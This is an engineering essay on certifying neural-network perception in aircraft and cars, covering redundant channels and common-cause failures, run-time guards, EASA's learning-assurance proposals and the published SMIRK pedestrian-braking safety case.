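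Suppose unfamiliar light would mislead all three networks on 10 landings in a million, and the filters catch nine of those cases. The system then has misleading data on one landing in a million and no data on nine. If either condition always leads to an accident, the total is still ten. A backup that could steer the aircraft in 99% of the cases with no data would reduce the total to about 1.1. If the filters also wrongly rejected usable images from all three cameras on another 20 landings in a million, the system without a backup would have 30 accidents per million landings, three times as many as without filters.

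In bow-tie terms, the filters and the extra channels are prevention barriers, and the pilot is the only clear recovery barrier, so the version without a human has no clear recovery barrier. Paul and colleagues mention that the flight management system would combine the networks' estimates with other sensor data, but they do not specify which data or whether the aircraft could steer by that data alone. An aircraft might be able to take off again early in its landing roll, or hold its direction with inertial sensors while it brakes. Engineers would have to add such a measure to the design and show that it works.

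*The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, by Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, describes a landing aid that shows how much safety depends on having a fallback. The aid's neural networks are meant to detect runway lights, surfaces and markings in fog, so that the pilot can decide whether to continue descending. If the aid detects nothing, the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away.

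| Failure of the landing aid | Severity | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Finds no reference object by the decision height | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loses the reference object below the decision height | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Loses it in the last 100 feet | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Matches what it detects to the wrong runway object | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |

Discarding a doubtful image makes sense for most of the approach. The aid also compares each detection with a stored map of the runway and ignores detections that do not match. Discarding data becomes steadily less useful as the aircraft descends, and Paul and colleagues treat missing data after touchdown as just as dangerous as wrong data.

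### A network that is worse at night

Paul and colleagues used public data and models from Stanford University for the network. The images come from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna as it moves along one runway. The developers cropped each image and reduced it to 8 by 16 grey pixels, which kept the network small enough for a mathematical verification tool. They trained one model for each of four conditions (morning, afternoon, overcast and night) and a fifth on all of them together. The table gives each model's loss, which adds the squared errors in distance and angle, so a lower loss is better.

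| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The afternoon model does well in any daylight but fails badly at night. Training on all conditions fixes most of this, and the combined model does better at night than the model trained only on night images. The combined model's night loss is still about five times its daytime loss. Because the loss is based on squared errors, a typical error at night is roughly twice as large as in the day.

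The training set contained 45,118 night images, slightly more than for any other condition, so a shortage of them cannot explain the difference. The night images are probably harder to interpret, at least after the developers shrink them to 128 pixels. However, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that on some runways, lit centreline lights helped a related taxiing network estimate its position at night, so that it avoided a failure that occurred in a similar scene by day.

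The loss cannot be converted into a failure probability, because it combines distance and angle in one number and an average can hide a few very large errors. Paul and colleagues do not set a limit that the network has to meet. The results do show that nightfall can make the network perform worse, and it would affect all three cameras at the same time.

### When channels fail together

Suppose that each channel gives misleading data on one landing in 1,000, that the flight management system follows any two channels that agree, and that two misled channels always agree. There are three possible pairs of channels. If the channels fail independently, the probability that at least two mislead it is about:

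3 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000003

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's errors have a cause that misleads all three, such as an unusual pattern of lights. This adds:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

The shared cause adds 10 failures in a million to the original 3, even though it accounts for only one error in a hundred. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, describes the same effect for two barriers. If *q*cc is the probability that a common cause defeats both, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their failure probabilities when it is absent, then:

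*P*(both fail) = *q*cc + (1 − *q*cc) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

When *q*₁ and *q*₂ are small, their product is much smaller, so *q*cc makes up most of the total. The shared cause therefore matters relatively more as the channels improve. If each channel gave misleading output on one landing in 100,000, independent failures would cause the system to fail on 0.3 landings in a billion. That is within the limit for critical functions of one failure in a billion flight hours, counting each landing as one flight hour. If 1% of each channel's failures had a shared cause, the total would be about 100 in a billion.

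Nobody can estimate the shared fraction from the Stanford data, because all the images come from the right wing. A simulator could render the same landing from all three positions, so engineers could count how often the networks are wrong at the same time.

An experiment with road images gives some idea of how often all the channels might be wrong at once. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested object detectors in a driving simulator. For each image, they measured the share of objects, including false detections, that every channel got wrong. This share averaged 19.4% for one detector with one camera. If three channels with that error rate failed independently, they would all be wrong on only 0.7% of objects.

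| Arrangement | Wrong in every channel | Accuracy score by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19.4% | 0.52 |
| One detector, three cameras | 13.3% | 0.40 |
| Three different detectors, one camera | 6.8% | 0.56 |

Three cameras with the same detector reduced shared errors by less than a third, and a majority vote among them was less accurate than the central camera alone. This is partly because Nagao and Machida scored the side cameras on objects visible from the centre. Using different detectors helped more, but only if their designs differed substantially. Two detectors from the same family, YOLOv5n and YOLOv8n, shared errors on 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for two with unrelated designs.

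The runway system resembles the arrangement with three cameras and one detector, because Paul and colleagues consider a single trained model and do not require the channels to differ. Their cameras are much further apart than the neighbouring cameras in the driving test, which were 30 centimetres apart, so glare or dirt is less likely to affect all of them. But the distance does not help with a weakness that all the networks learned from the same data.

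Even separately developed software tends to share mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 programs on a million test cases, and at least two programs failed together on 429 of the cases, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent. The most common mistake was drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs made this mistake, across different agents and programming languages.

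Majority voting still reduced failures, from 387 cases for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. If the failures had been independent, an average group would have failed less than once, based on the published failure counts. An engineer can therefore expect some benefit from dissimilar channels, but should not calculate it by multiplying their failure rates.

Different kinds of sensor can also fail from the same cause. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using sensors that work on different principles can reduce the shared influences on performance but not eliminate them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds to the shared causes software and calibration faults that arise before a vehicle combines its sensor data. With a calibration fault, each sensor can appear healthy while reporting objects in the wrong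 place. In the runway system, a maintenance crew could cause such a fault by replacing all three cameras with a slightly different model.

The alert for disagreement does not cover these cases. If two channels make the same error, they agree, so the condition that all three disagree is not met. The requirement also does not specify what should happen when the filters have blocked all three inputs. Even when the alert works, it may come late. At 60 knots and 2 degrees off course, an aircraft drifts sideways by about 1 metre per second. The ten cycles before the alert take one second if the system runs ten times per second. At one cycle per second, the rate at which the Stanford team collected its images, the aircraft would drift almost 11 metres in that time.

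### Choosing an arrangement of channels

Aviation engineers choose from a few standard arrangements, called architectural patterns. Fenn and colleagues analyse how well several of them work when one component is a neural network. They examine the single channel, the monitor and the backup in detail, but they only list dissimilar designs and only name triple redundancy. The table's entries for similar and dissimilar channels therefore rest on the evidence above.

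| Pattern | What it protects against | What engineers must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Nothing beyond the network's own reliability | The network meets the whole safety target by itself |
| Similar channels | A fault in one channel, such as a dead camera | The channels share very few errors, and the system can tell which output to use |
| Dissimilar channels | Also errors specific to one sensor, design or training set | The differences make the channels fail on different inputs |
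| Command with monitor | Wrong output | The monitor catches every dangerous error in time, and the aircraft can safely do without the output |
| Backup | Missing output | The main channel recognises its own failures, and the backup can finish the task |

The runway system needs both a monitor and a backup, because missing and wrong data are equally dangerous. A monitor can shut off a wrong output, but this is only safe if the aircraft can manage without that output. In the basic pattern, a backup replaces a missing output only if the main channel reports that it has failed, and a network that produces a wrong output with high confidence will not report a failure. Combining the two gives the run-time assurance already described for taxiing aircraft.

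Combining the patterns also changes how rigorously engineers must develop each part. If the monitor and the backup meet level A, current practice lets ordinary complex software between them meet level C instead. Fenn and colleagues doubt that a neural network qualifies for this reduction. The monitor would have to detect all of the network's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and many monitors for unfamiliar inputs use machine learning themselves. Engineers can also claim the reduction only once in a design, so if they have used it for the whole system, they cannot use it again for one of its parts.

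Some newer patterns suit other tasks better than runway alignment. One replaces an uncertain estimate with a safe worst-case value, for example by assuming that a road is slippery. The runway system has no such value, because steering too far in either direction takes the aircraft off the runway. Another pattern divides the inputs between a network and a conventional component. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the conventional component is a lookup table of the inputs for which a collision-avoidance network is known to give wrong answers. This works when engineers can check every relevant input in advance, which they cannot do with camera images.

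### Where assurance should rest

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) base the choice of pattern on which component engineers have good reason to trust. They argue that testing alone cannot justify a claim of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. After *n* hours without a failure and with no other information, the chance of another *n* failure-free hours is only about 50%. A billion-hour test would take one aircraft about 115,000 years.

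Conventional aircraft systems can meet the limit because engineers understand them well. If this knowledge makes engineers 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, then *n* failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Engineers can also justify a fleet's operation one year at a time. They might need confidence in 100,000 hours for the first year, which would take 10,000 hours of testing, and they can then use that year's experience to justify the next. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this reasoning applies to neural networks, because nobody understands them well enough to have the initial confidence.

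Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assurance to rest on a guard, a conventionally built component that provides run-time assurance. Like the monitors for taxiing, the guard cannot rely on the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position. Adding a second, different network helps somewhat, but they see no feasible way to validate that two networks fail independently, because some situations are hard for any network to interpret. By this standard, the flight management system in the runway case is a weak guard because, although it may be conventional software, it can only check whether the three networks agree.

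One objection to simple guards is that they act crudely. Emergency braking is a poor response to many dangers on the road, and a guard that reacts late or raises false alarms may be unacceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and propose several layers, as in a nuclear power station. There, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a simple shutdown system is the last resort. The middle layer could use machine learning and would not have to be highly reliable, because its purpose is to make the last resort rarely necessary. They also suggest using several simple guards, each designed for a narrow set of conditions, with a trusted detector to select the right one.

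A more basic difficulty is that some tasks have no conventional alternative to learned perception. A guard for city driving, for example, has to recognise pedestrians. Bansal and colleagues reduce this difficulty by letting a monitor use some of the network's outputs. The guard could then detect an obstacle itself but rely on the learned system to identify the obstacle's lane. Their safety guarantee holds provided that the information the guard takes from the network is independent of the function it protects, and engineers still have to justify that independence.

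*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) agrees that results on held-out test images are not enough, and proposes monitoring the network's internal features as further evidence. It acknowledges that modern networks still cannot be fully explained. Such evidence could strengthen the case for a particular channel, but it cannot yet replace an independent guard at level A.

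The argument for a guard is stronger on a runway than in a city because the runway's position is fixed and surveyed. Conventional instruments can therefore measure how far the aircraft is from the centreline, as Cofer's GPS and inertial monitors did for taxiing. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a landing system that uses camera images alongside GPS and radio signals from the ground. The system uses machine learning only to find the runway in the image.

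Neural networks may still be useful even if these instruments can keep the aircraft on the runway. A guard only has to prevent an accident, so it can be less precise than the system that normally steers. Many airports also lack the ground equipment for landing in poor visibility. Fenn and colleagues raise a similar question, asking why a system needs machine learning if a conventional backup can do the whole job. A guard based on GPS and inertial sensors would give the runway system the recovery barrier it lacks when no pilot is on board.

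### Intent, correctness and innocuity

Paul and colleagues organise their safety argument around the Overarching Properties, three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as another way to approve software that existing standards do not suit. Intent means that the written requirements correctly and completely describe what the system should do. Correctness means that the finished system meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond the requirements has no unacceptable effect. For each property, Paul and colleagues state a claim and the premises that engineers must support with evidence.

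To establish intent, engineers must show that the requirements are complete and that the training data suits the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. The example requirements are incomplete because they have the system compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway but not the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline. An aircraft rolling parallel to the centreline but 10 metres to one side has an angle error of zero, so a system that reported only the angle would meet the requirement without detecting the offset.

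Another requirement, for disturbed images, is that the training data include every known variation, apart from deliberate attacks, that could affect the network's output. Paul and colleagues call this requirement notional and do not assess its quality. The requirement's main weakness is that it covers the data and not the network's performance. The Stanford model was trained on more than 45,000 night images and still performed much worse at night.

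For correctness, the engineers who approve the network must use different data from the engineers who develop it, so that neither group tunes its work to the other's images. They test the network once after training and again on the aircraft's own computer or a suitable substitute. Every image must be cropped and shrunk in flight exactly as it was in testing, because a change could invalidate the test results. These rules are sensible, but the tests also need a pass mark. To judge whether a loss of 15.7 is acceptable, engineers would first have to work out how large a steering error the aircraft can tolerate, and for how long.

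Innocuity is the hardest of the three to show, because reviewers cannot trace a network's parameters to requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore ask engineers to list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to show that a requirement on the network or on a later component addresses each one. The list includes ordinary errors on unfamiliar images, even though developers expect any network to make some. They reason that if every item has an effective measure against it, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

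This conclusion holds only if the list is complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove. It also depends on the measures working. For a wrong estimate from an ordinary image, the measure is the alert that the flight management system gives when all three channels disagree. If night or a calibration fault causes similar errors in two channels, the system gives no alert, and the argument for innocuity fails even though the error was on the list.

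Paul and colleagues present the argument as a framework, without evidence for its premises. Their open questions include how to define the images a filter should reject, how to test whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions, how to detect network failures in flight, and how to assign a network a failure probability like that of an ordinary sensor. For this system, engineers would also need the probability that two or three networks fail on the same landing.

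## How aviation rules require hazards and measures to be documented

A company that wants to put a neural network on a civil aircraft must document for the regulator what could go wrong and what prevents it. Three industry standards cover most of this work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how they fit together.

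ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. Engineers follow it to write requirements, confirm that they are the right ones, and check that the finished system meets them. ARP4761A covers the safety assessment, which runs alongside development. It describes the methods, such as fault trees, and the results of the assessment determine the development assurance level of each part. DO-178C covers software, and the number of objectives that developers must meet rises from 26 at level D to 71 at level A.

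None of the three standards is law, but regulators accept them as one way of showing that an aircraft complies with the certification rules. For large aeroplanes, these rules require that failures with worse effects be less likely, and that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is.

### The paperwork for one alert

If the makers of the No Entry sign alert applied for approval, they would begin with a functional hazard assessment, which lists what the system should do, how each function could fail, and how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board. Despite the assessment's name, its entries are failure conditions, which are closer to top events than to hazards. The alert needs at least three entries: it stops working and the crew know, it misses a sign without anyone knowing, and it sounds when there is no sign.

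Engineers then grade each entry by severity. Pai's "minor" rating for a missing alert depends on pilots keeping their own lookout, which appears in the hazard assessment only as an assumption behind that rating. If pilots start to look out less, the figures in the documents will stay the same unless somebody re-examines the assumption.

The next document is the preliminary system safety assessment. For each failure condition, engineers work down through the proposed design to find the combinations of faults that could cause it. They do this before the design is final so the results can become requirements. Pai's division of the permitted failures among the alert's parts belongs in this assessment.

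Under ARP4761A, engineers also look separately for common causes of failure. They check for errors shared by similar components, for equipment installed so close together that one leak or fire could disable all of it, and for outside events such as bird strikes. The first check would cover the runway alignment system's three networks, which all have the same weakness at night. A bow tie has no standard place for these checks.

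The requirements pass to the developers, who produce the development assurance evidence: plans, reviews, test results and records of every change. In the final system safety assessment, engineers replace the early estimates in the fault tree with results from the finished system. For the alert, those results should come from the test on whole approaches.

Documentation continues after a system enters service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, the European regulator EASA says that its proposed rules will require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. An ordinary fault log would be of little use for the alert, because the system produces no fault message when it misses a sign. The operator would have to compare the aircraft's recorded route with a map of the airport's signs to find out how often the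 alert failed to trigger.

| Part of the bow tie | Where the alert's documents contain it |
|---|---|
| Threats, such as a camera fault or a faded sign | Fault tree in the preliminary safety assessment |
| The alert as a prevention barrier | Requirements and development assurance evidence |
| The pilots' lookout as a prevention barrier | Assumption behind the severity rating |
| Top event: the aircraft passes the sign | Effect of a missing alert in the functional hazard assessment |
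| Recovery barriers, such as a controller's radio call | Assumption behind the severity rating, or nowhere |
| Consequence: a collision | Severity rating in the functional hazard assessment |
| Integrity of the alert | Final safety assessment, then in-service records |

None of the three standards requires a bow tie or a document called a safety architecture. EASA's guidance on machine learning sets objectives, and Werner and colleagues note that it leaves the choice of tools and processes to the developer. An applicant may therefore use a bow tie, but the regulator will still expect the documents above.

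Recovery barriers, the measures that limit damage after a failure, are the least well documented in this arrangement. Aircraft engineers grade a failure's severity by its effect after the crew has responded, so the grade includes the effect of these measures without showing it separately. A reviewer who wants to know how much a severity grade depends on the controller's radio call has to ask the people who assigned the grade.

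### Where tracing stops

DO-178C depends on traceability. From level C upwards, developers must link each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, and link those to source code. They write tests from the requirements and then check which lines of code the tests run. A line that no test runs may belong to a requirement that nobody wrote down, or it may have no purpose.

Tracing code to requirements and measuring which lines the tests run are not effective checks on a neural network, even when engineers follow every rule. The program consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, which engineers can easily trace to requirements. Processing one photograph of an empty taxiway may run nearly every line, which would make the coverage report almost perfect even if nobody had tested the network on a sign. The network's response to a sign depends on its parameters, and reviewers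 cannot trace a particular parameter to a requirement.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) correctly attributes the difficulty of tracing to the statistical link between a network's requirements and its implementation. It also blames varying outputs for the same input, but a network with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input. Pai's minor rating would place the function at level D, where DO-178C does not require tracing down to source code. The problem becomes acute for functions whose failure would have more serious effects.

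EASA replaces this tracing with learning assurance, which Werner and colleagues explain as the actions that give sufficient confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running networks on aircraft, describes the work as a W-shaped sequence. In the first V, developers design the model and validate it. In the second, they implement it on the aircraft's computer and verify it there, because a conversion error could change the behaviour of a network that had passed every earlier test.

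Developers must also show that their data covers the conditions of use. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) names two EASA objectives on this, DM-08 and LM-16. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of conditions into boxes and check how much data falls into each. The number of boxes grows quickly as conditions are added. If the developers of the alert distinguished eight conditions, such as distance, rain and sun angle, and split each into five bands, they would have 390,625 boxes. The 26,393 test images that Pai calculated would leave at least 93% of them empty. Developers can merge boxes or rule out impossible combinations, but they must justify each decision.

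### What EASA has proposed

EASA has developed its approach through a series of concept papers, which are guidance. In Issue 02 (March 2024), EASA states that the objectives are not yet definitive. These objectives can still bind an individual applicant. In *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, EASA asks applicants to show that they comply with every applicable objective in Issue 01.

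EASA published the first proposed rules on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice responds to the EU's AI Act and sets out general requirements for trustworthy AI across aviation. In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge). EASA (2026) describes this issue as the last one planned under its current AI roadmap.

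Both documents classify systems into levels by how much authority the AI has. These levels are separate from the development assurance levels A to E. The descriptions below follow a paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, and the level given for each example is approximate.

| AI level | Division of work | Example from the earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | None |
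| 1 | AI assists a person who decides | No Entry sign alert |
| 2 | AI acts automatically under human oversight | A version that brakes by itself while the pilots watch |
| 3 | AI operates with limited or no human intervention | Runway alignment with incapacitated pilots |

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's article, EASA says that it has also limited how critical the AI systems may be for now and has ruled out learning during operation. Developers must retrain a model offline and release it as a controlled change. If the alert's network kept learning during operation, its final safety assessment would no longer describe the network in use.

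In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to any rules that could give AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations. It wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers. That position would rule out much of Level 2, including an automatic brake that could act faster than a distracted pilot.

#### From operating conditions to the safety assessment

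Werner and colleagues quote several objectives from Issue 02 that supply material for the hazard analysis. CO-06 calls for a "functional decomposition and allocation down to the lowest level", which gives engineers the functions whose failures they must assess. CO-04 calls for "the capture of specific operational limitations and assumptions". The pilots' lookout and the dry surface that gives the alert's counting rule enough time both belong there. Issue 02 covers the causes and effects of failures, and the measures against them, in separate chapters on safety assessment and safety risk mitigation.

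EASA uses two terms for operating conditions where road engineers use one. The operational domain (OD) applies to the whole system, while the operational design domain applies only to the part containing the model and is more detailed. Objective DA-03 requires applicants to take the parameters of the model's domain and "trace them to the corresponding parameters pertaining to the OD when applicable". For example, "taxiing in rain" at system level might become a range of contrast values and a permitted number of drops on the lens at model level.

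This pair of domains partly replaces traceability to code. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA calls the pair a "proxy" for that traceability. Engineers can tell whether the system was within its declared conditions when it produced an answer, even though they cannot tell which requirement produced it. The proxy is weaker than traceability because the network can still be wrong about an ordinary sign in permitted light.

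In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA therefore asks for a clear link between AI assurance and the aviation safety assessment. For the alert, this means reporting unconfirmed signs, which are the event in the fault tree, as well as misses on single images.

#### When risk remains

Some risk will remain because engineers cannot fully explain or test the network. In the 2022 special condition, EASA lists this residual risk of the "AI black box" among the problems its guidance addresses. Safety risk mitigation is one of the four building blocks of EASA's framework, and an independent monitor with a conventional backup, as on the taxiing aircraft, is an obvious way to provide it. Issue 02 has only about two pages on this block, compared with 38 on learning assurance.

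According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 applies the block to advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight. One new idea is delegated oversight, in which an independent system monitors the automation in place of a person. This system resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's guard, and it has the same weakness if it also needs a neural network to detect the runway.

A functional hazard assessment counts the harm a system does when it fails, but not the accidents it prevents. Another proposal, which mefby reports as "net safety benefit", would let applicants develop an AI system to one assurance level lower if they show that it makes operations safer overall. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures and would set a minimum level for the rest.

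A bow tie can represent both the benefit and the risk of an alert, since it shows the alert as a barrier and can include its false alarms as a threat. However, the proposal is circular, because the applicant would use the benefit to justify less rigorous development, while the size of that benefit depends on how reliably the system works. Experience from "shadow operations", in which the system runs without influencing the flight, could provide independent evidence.

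### What is in force at the end of 2026

EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE, its American counterpart, are still writing the detailed engineering standard, which will carry the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recorded the same status on 2 October. Older publications give various target dates. The industry expects regulators to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, which would give it the standing that DO-178C has for ordinary software.

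Companies are already trying out the draft. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) applies it together with DO-178C to a model that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. EUROCAE does not plan to publish supporting information, use cases and an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning until June 2027, so EASA's concept paper will cover at least one technique before the standard does.

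The European rules are further from taking effect. The public comment period on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to the comments by 10 September, according to AVweb. A second proposal, which had not been published by then, will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and airspace for drones, among others. Until that proposal becomes law, applicants for aircraft approval depend on special conditions and direct discussion with the agency.

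The United States has no equivalent rule. The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described American and European guidance as still in development. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The research for it ended in September 2024, so it does not assess the later European proposals.

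The best-documented candidate for a first certificate is PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean that detects other aircraft and warns the pilot. The earlier joint report by EASA and Daedalean includes a functional hazard assessment for such a detector. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported in June that the company was aiming for level C, had completed two of four regulatory audits and expected approval by the end of the year. In October, AOPA, the US aircraft owners' association, still described the system as undergoing certification.

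In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that runway-overrun alerting could be certified first, ahead of traffic detection. It is unclear whether either has since been approved, and it would be premature to call any safety-related learned system on an aircraft certified. Progress beyond assistance may be much slower. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 before 2035.

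### Prescribed process or argued case

Under DO-178C, the leading example of assurance by prescribed process, software is acceptable if developers complete the listed activities and auditors agree that they did. A safety case instead requires the applicant to argue that the particular system is safe.

Supporters of prescribed process can point to DO-178C's accident record. Auditors also know what to look for, and applicants with similar products face similar demands. Safety cases have failed badly in at least one prominent instance, the Nimrod that the Royal Air Force lost over Afghanistan. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise and missed serious hazards. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

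The opposing argument is that a list of activities doesn't explain why completing them makes a system safe. Michael Holloway of NASA analyzed DO-178C to reconstruct the reasoning its writers left unstated. Decades of service make that omission tolerable for conventional software, but learning assurance has no such record. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also argues that neither ED-324 nor NPA 2025-07 contains a structural test of whether the governing documents are complete.

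The alert's developers could complete every listed activity and meet the required detection rate on single images, and the system could still miss too many signs because its errors come in runs of consecutive images. A safety case would have to include an inference from errors on images to errors on signs, which a reviewer could then question. But if neither the developers nor the reviewer noticed that this inference was needed, even a clearly presented safety case would be no better than a completed checklist.

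The two approaches overlap. Werner and colleagues present EASA's objectives as steps towards an assurance case, but acknowledge that their framework covers too few objectives to complete the case. The Overarching Properties, which Paul and colleagues used for the runway system, are closer to the argument-based approach. For learned functions, it is better to require the argument and use the prescribed activities as evidence within it, because nobody yet has the operating experience to show that the activities are enough by themselves.

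## A pedestrian emergency braking system and its published safety case

Few safety cases for learned components are public, so outsiders can seldom check whether the evidence supports the argument. SMIRK, an emergency braking system from Sweden, is an exception. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for its learned part, along with the code, images and test results. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the research institute RISE, which maintains the code, warns against using it in a real vehicle. Its detector is small and old by the standards of 2026. But the published counts are detailed enough for anyone to redo the calculations, and some of them support less favourable conclusions than Borg and colleagues drew.

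### From radar echo to brake

SMIRK uses a forward radar and one camera. The radar tracks objects ahead, and conventional software calculates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep their current speed and direction. If that time is under 4 seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters. The detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. SMIRK ignores any box that scores below 0.448.

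The detection must pass two more checks before the car brakes. An out-of-distribution monitor tests whether the contents of the box resemble the training images, and a set of rules rejects physical impossibilities, such as a pedestrian flying through the air. SMIRK brakes at full power if the detection passes both checks, and otherwise leaves braking to the driver.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unusual input. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole camera image, which let it detect large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. But the difference between a person and a cone was too small to stand out from the background, so they gave it only the part of the image inside the box. They also turned the monitor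 off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

The safety claim covers a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car travels at no more than 70 km/h, its sensors are clean and there is no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

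### Two hazards with opposite demands

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake when none is in the way, which they call ghost braking. Both are top events in a bow-tie analysis. The table is a reconstruction of the safety architecture around them.

| | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Radar does not report the person; detector misses them; monitor or rules reject a correct detection | Detector takes another object for a pedestrian |
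| Measures in data and training | Eight human figures at many distances, angles and speeds; partly hidden figures | Images of empty roads and cylinders; confidence threshold set to limit false detections |
| Measures in operation | Driver brakes | Radar must predict a collision; monitor and rules must accept the detection |
| Worst outcome | Car kills the pedestrian | Fatal crash, for example when a following car hits the braking one |

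SMIRK brakes only when the radar, detector, monitor and rules all agree, so each extra check can prevent ghost braking but also adds a way to miss a pedestrian. Unlike the radar brake in the earlier street example, which could override the driving network, SMIRK's radar cannot brake by itself, so it provides no backup when the detector fails.

Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as more severe than ghost braking, but also as more controllable, because the driver can still brake. They assumed that a driver could do almost nothing about ghost braking. The stated conditions exclude other traffic, so the researchers could count cases of ghost braking in the tests, but none could cause a rear-end collision.

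The detector's confidence threshold affects both hazards. A lower threshold finds more pedestrians and also accepts more false detections. Suppose that missing a pedestrian is four times as harmful as ghost braking, and let *p* be the probability that the object is a pedestrian. Braking is the better choice when:

4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.2

Now suppose that an attentive driver would brake in time in nine out of ten cases that SMIRK misses. The expected harm of a miss falls from 4 to 0.4, and the condition becomes:

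0.4*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.71

These figures are invented, and a network's confidence score is not a reliable probability, but they show that the right threshold depends strongly on the driver. If drivers come to rely on the system and pay less attention, a threshold that suited attentive drivers will be too high.

Borg and colleagues first set a limit on false detections, 0.1% of images in their validation data, and chose 0.448 to meet it. They then tested whether the resulting number of missed pedestrians was acceptable.

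### The six stages of AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Each stage produces part of a structured argument and the evidence for it.

| Stage | What engineers have to show | SMIRK's evidence |
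|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component's safety requirements follow from the system's hazards | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the system and its operating conditions |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements capture what safety demands | Two safety requirements, six on performance and four on robustness; results of a formal review |
| 3. Data | The data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Data requirements, generation log, three datasets and validation results |
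| 4. Learning | The development choices are sound and the model passes internal tests | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Verification log and independent test results |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the whole system | Driving scenarios, integration test results and a log of known errors |

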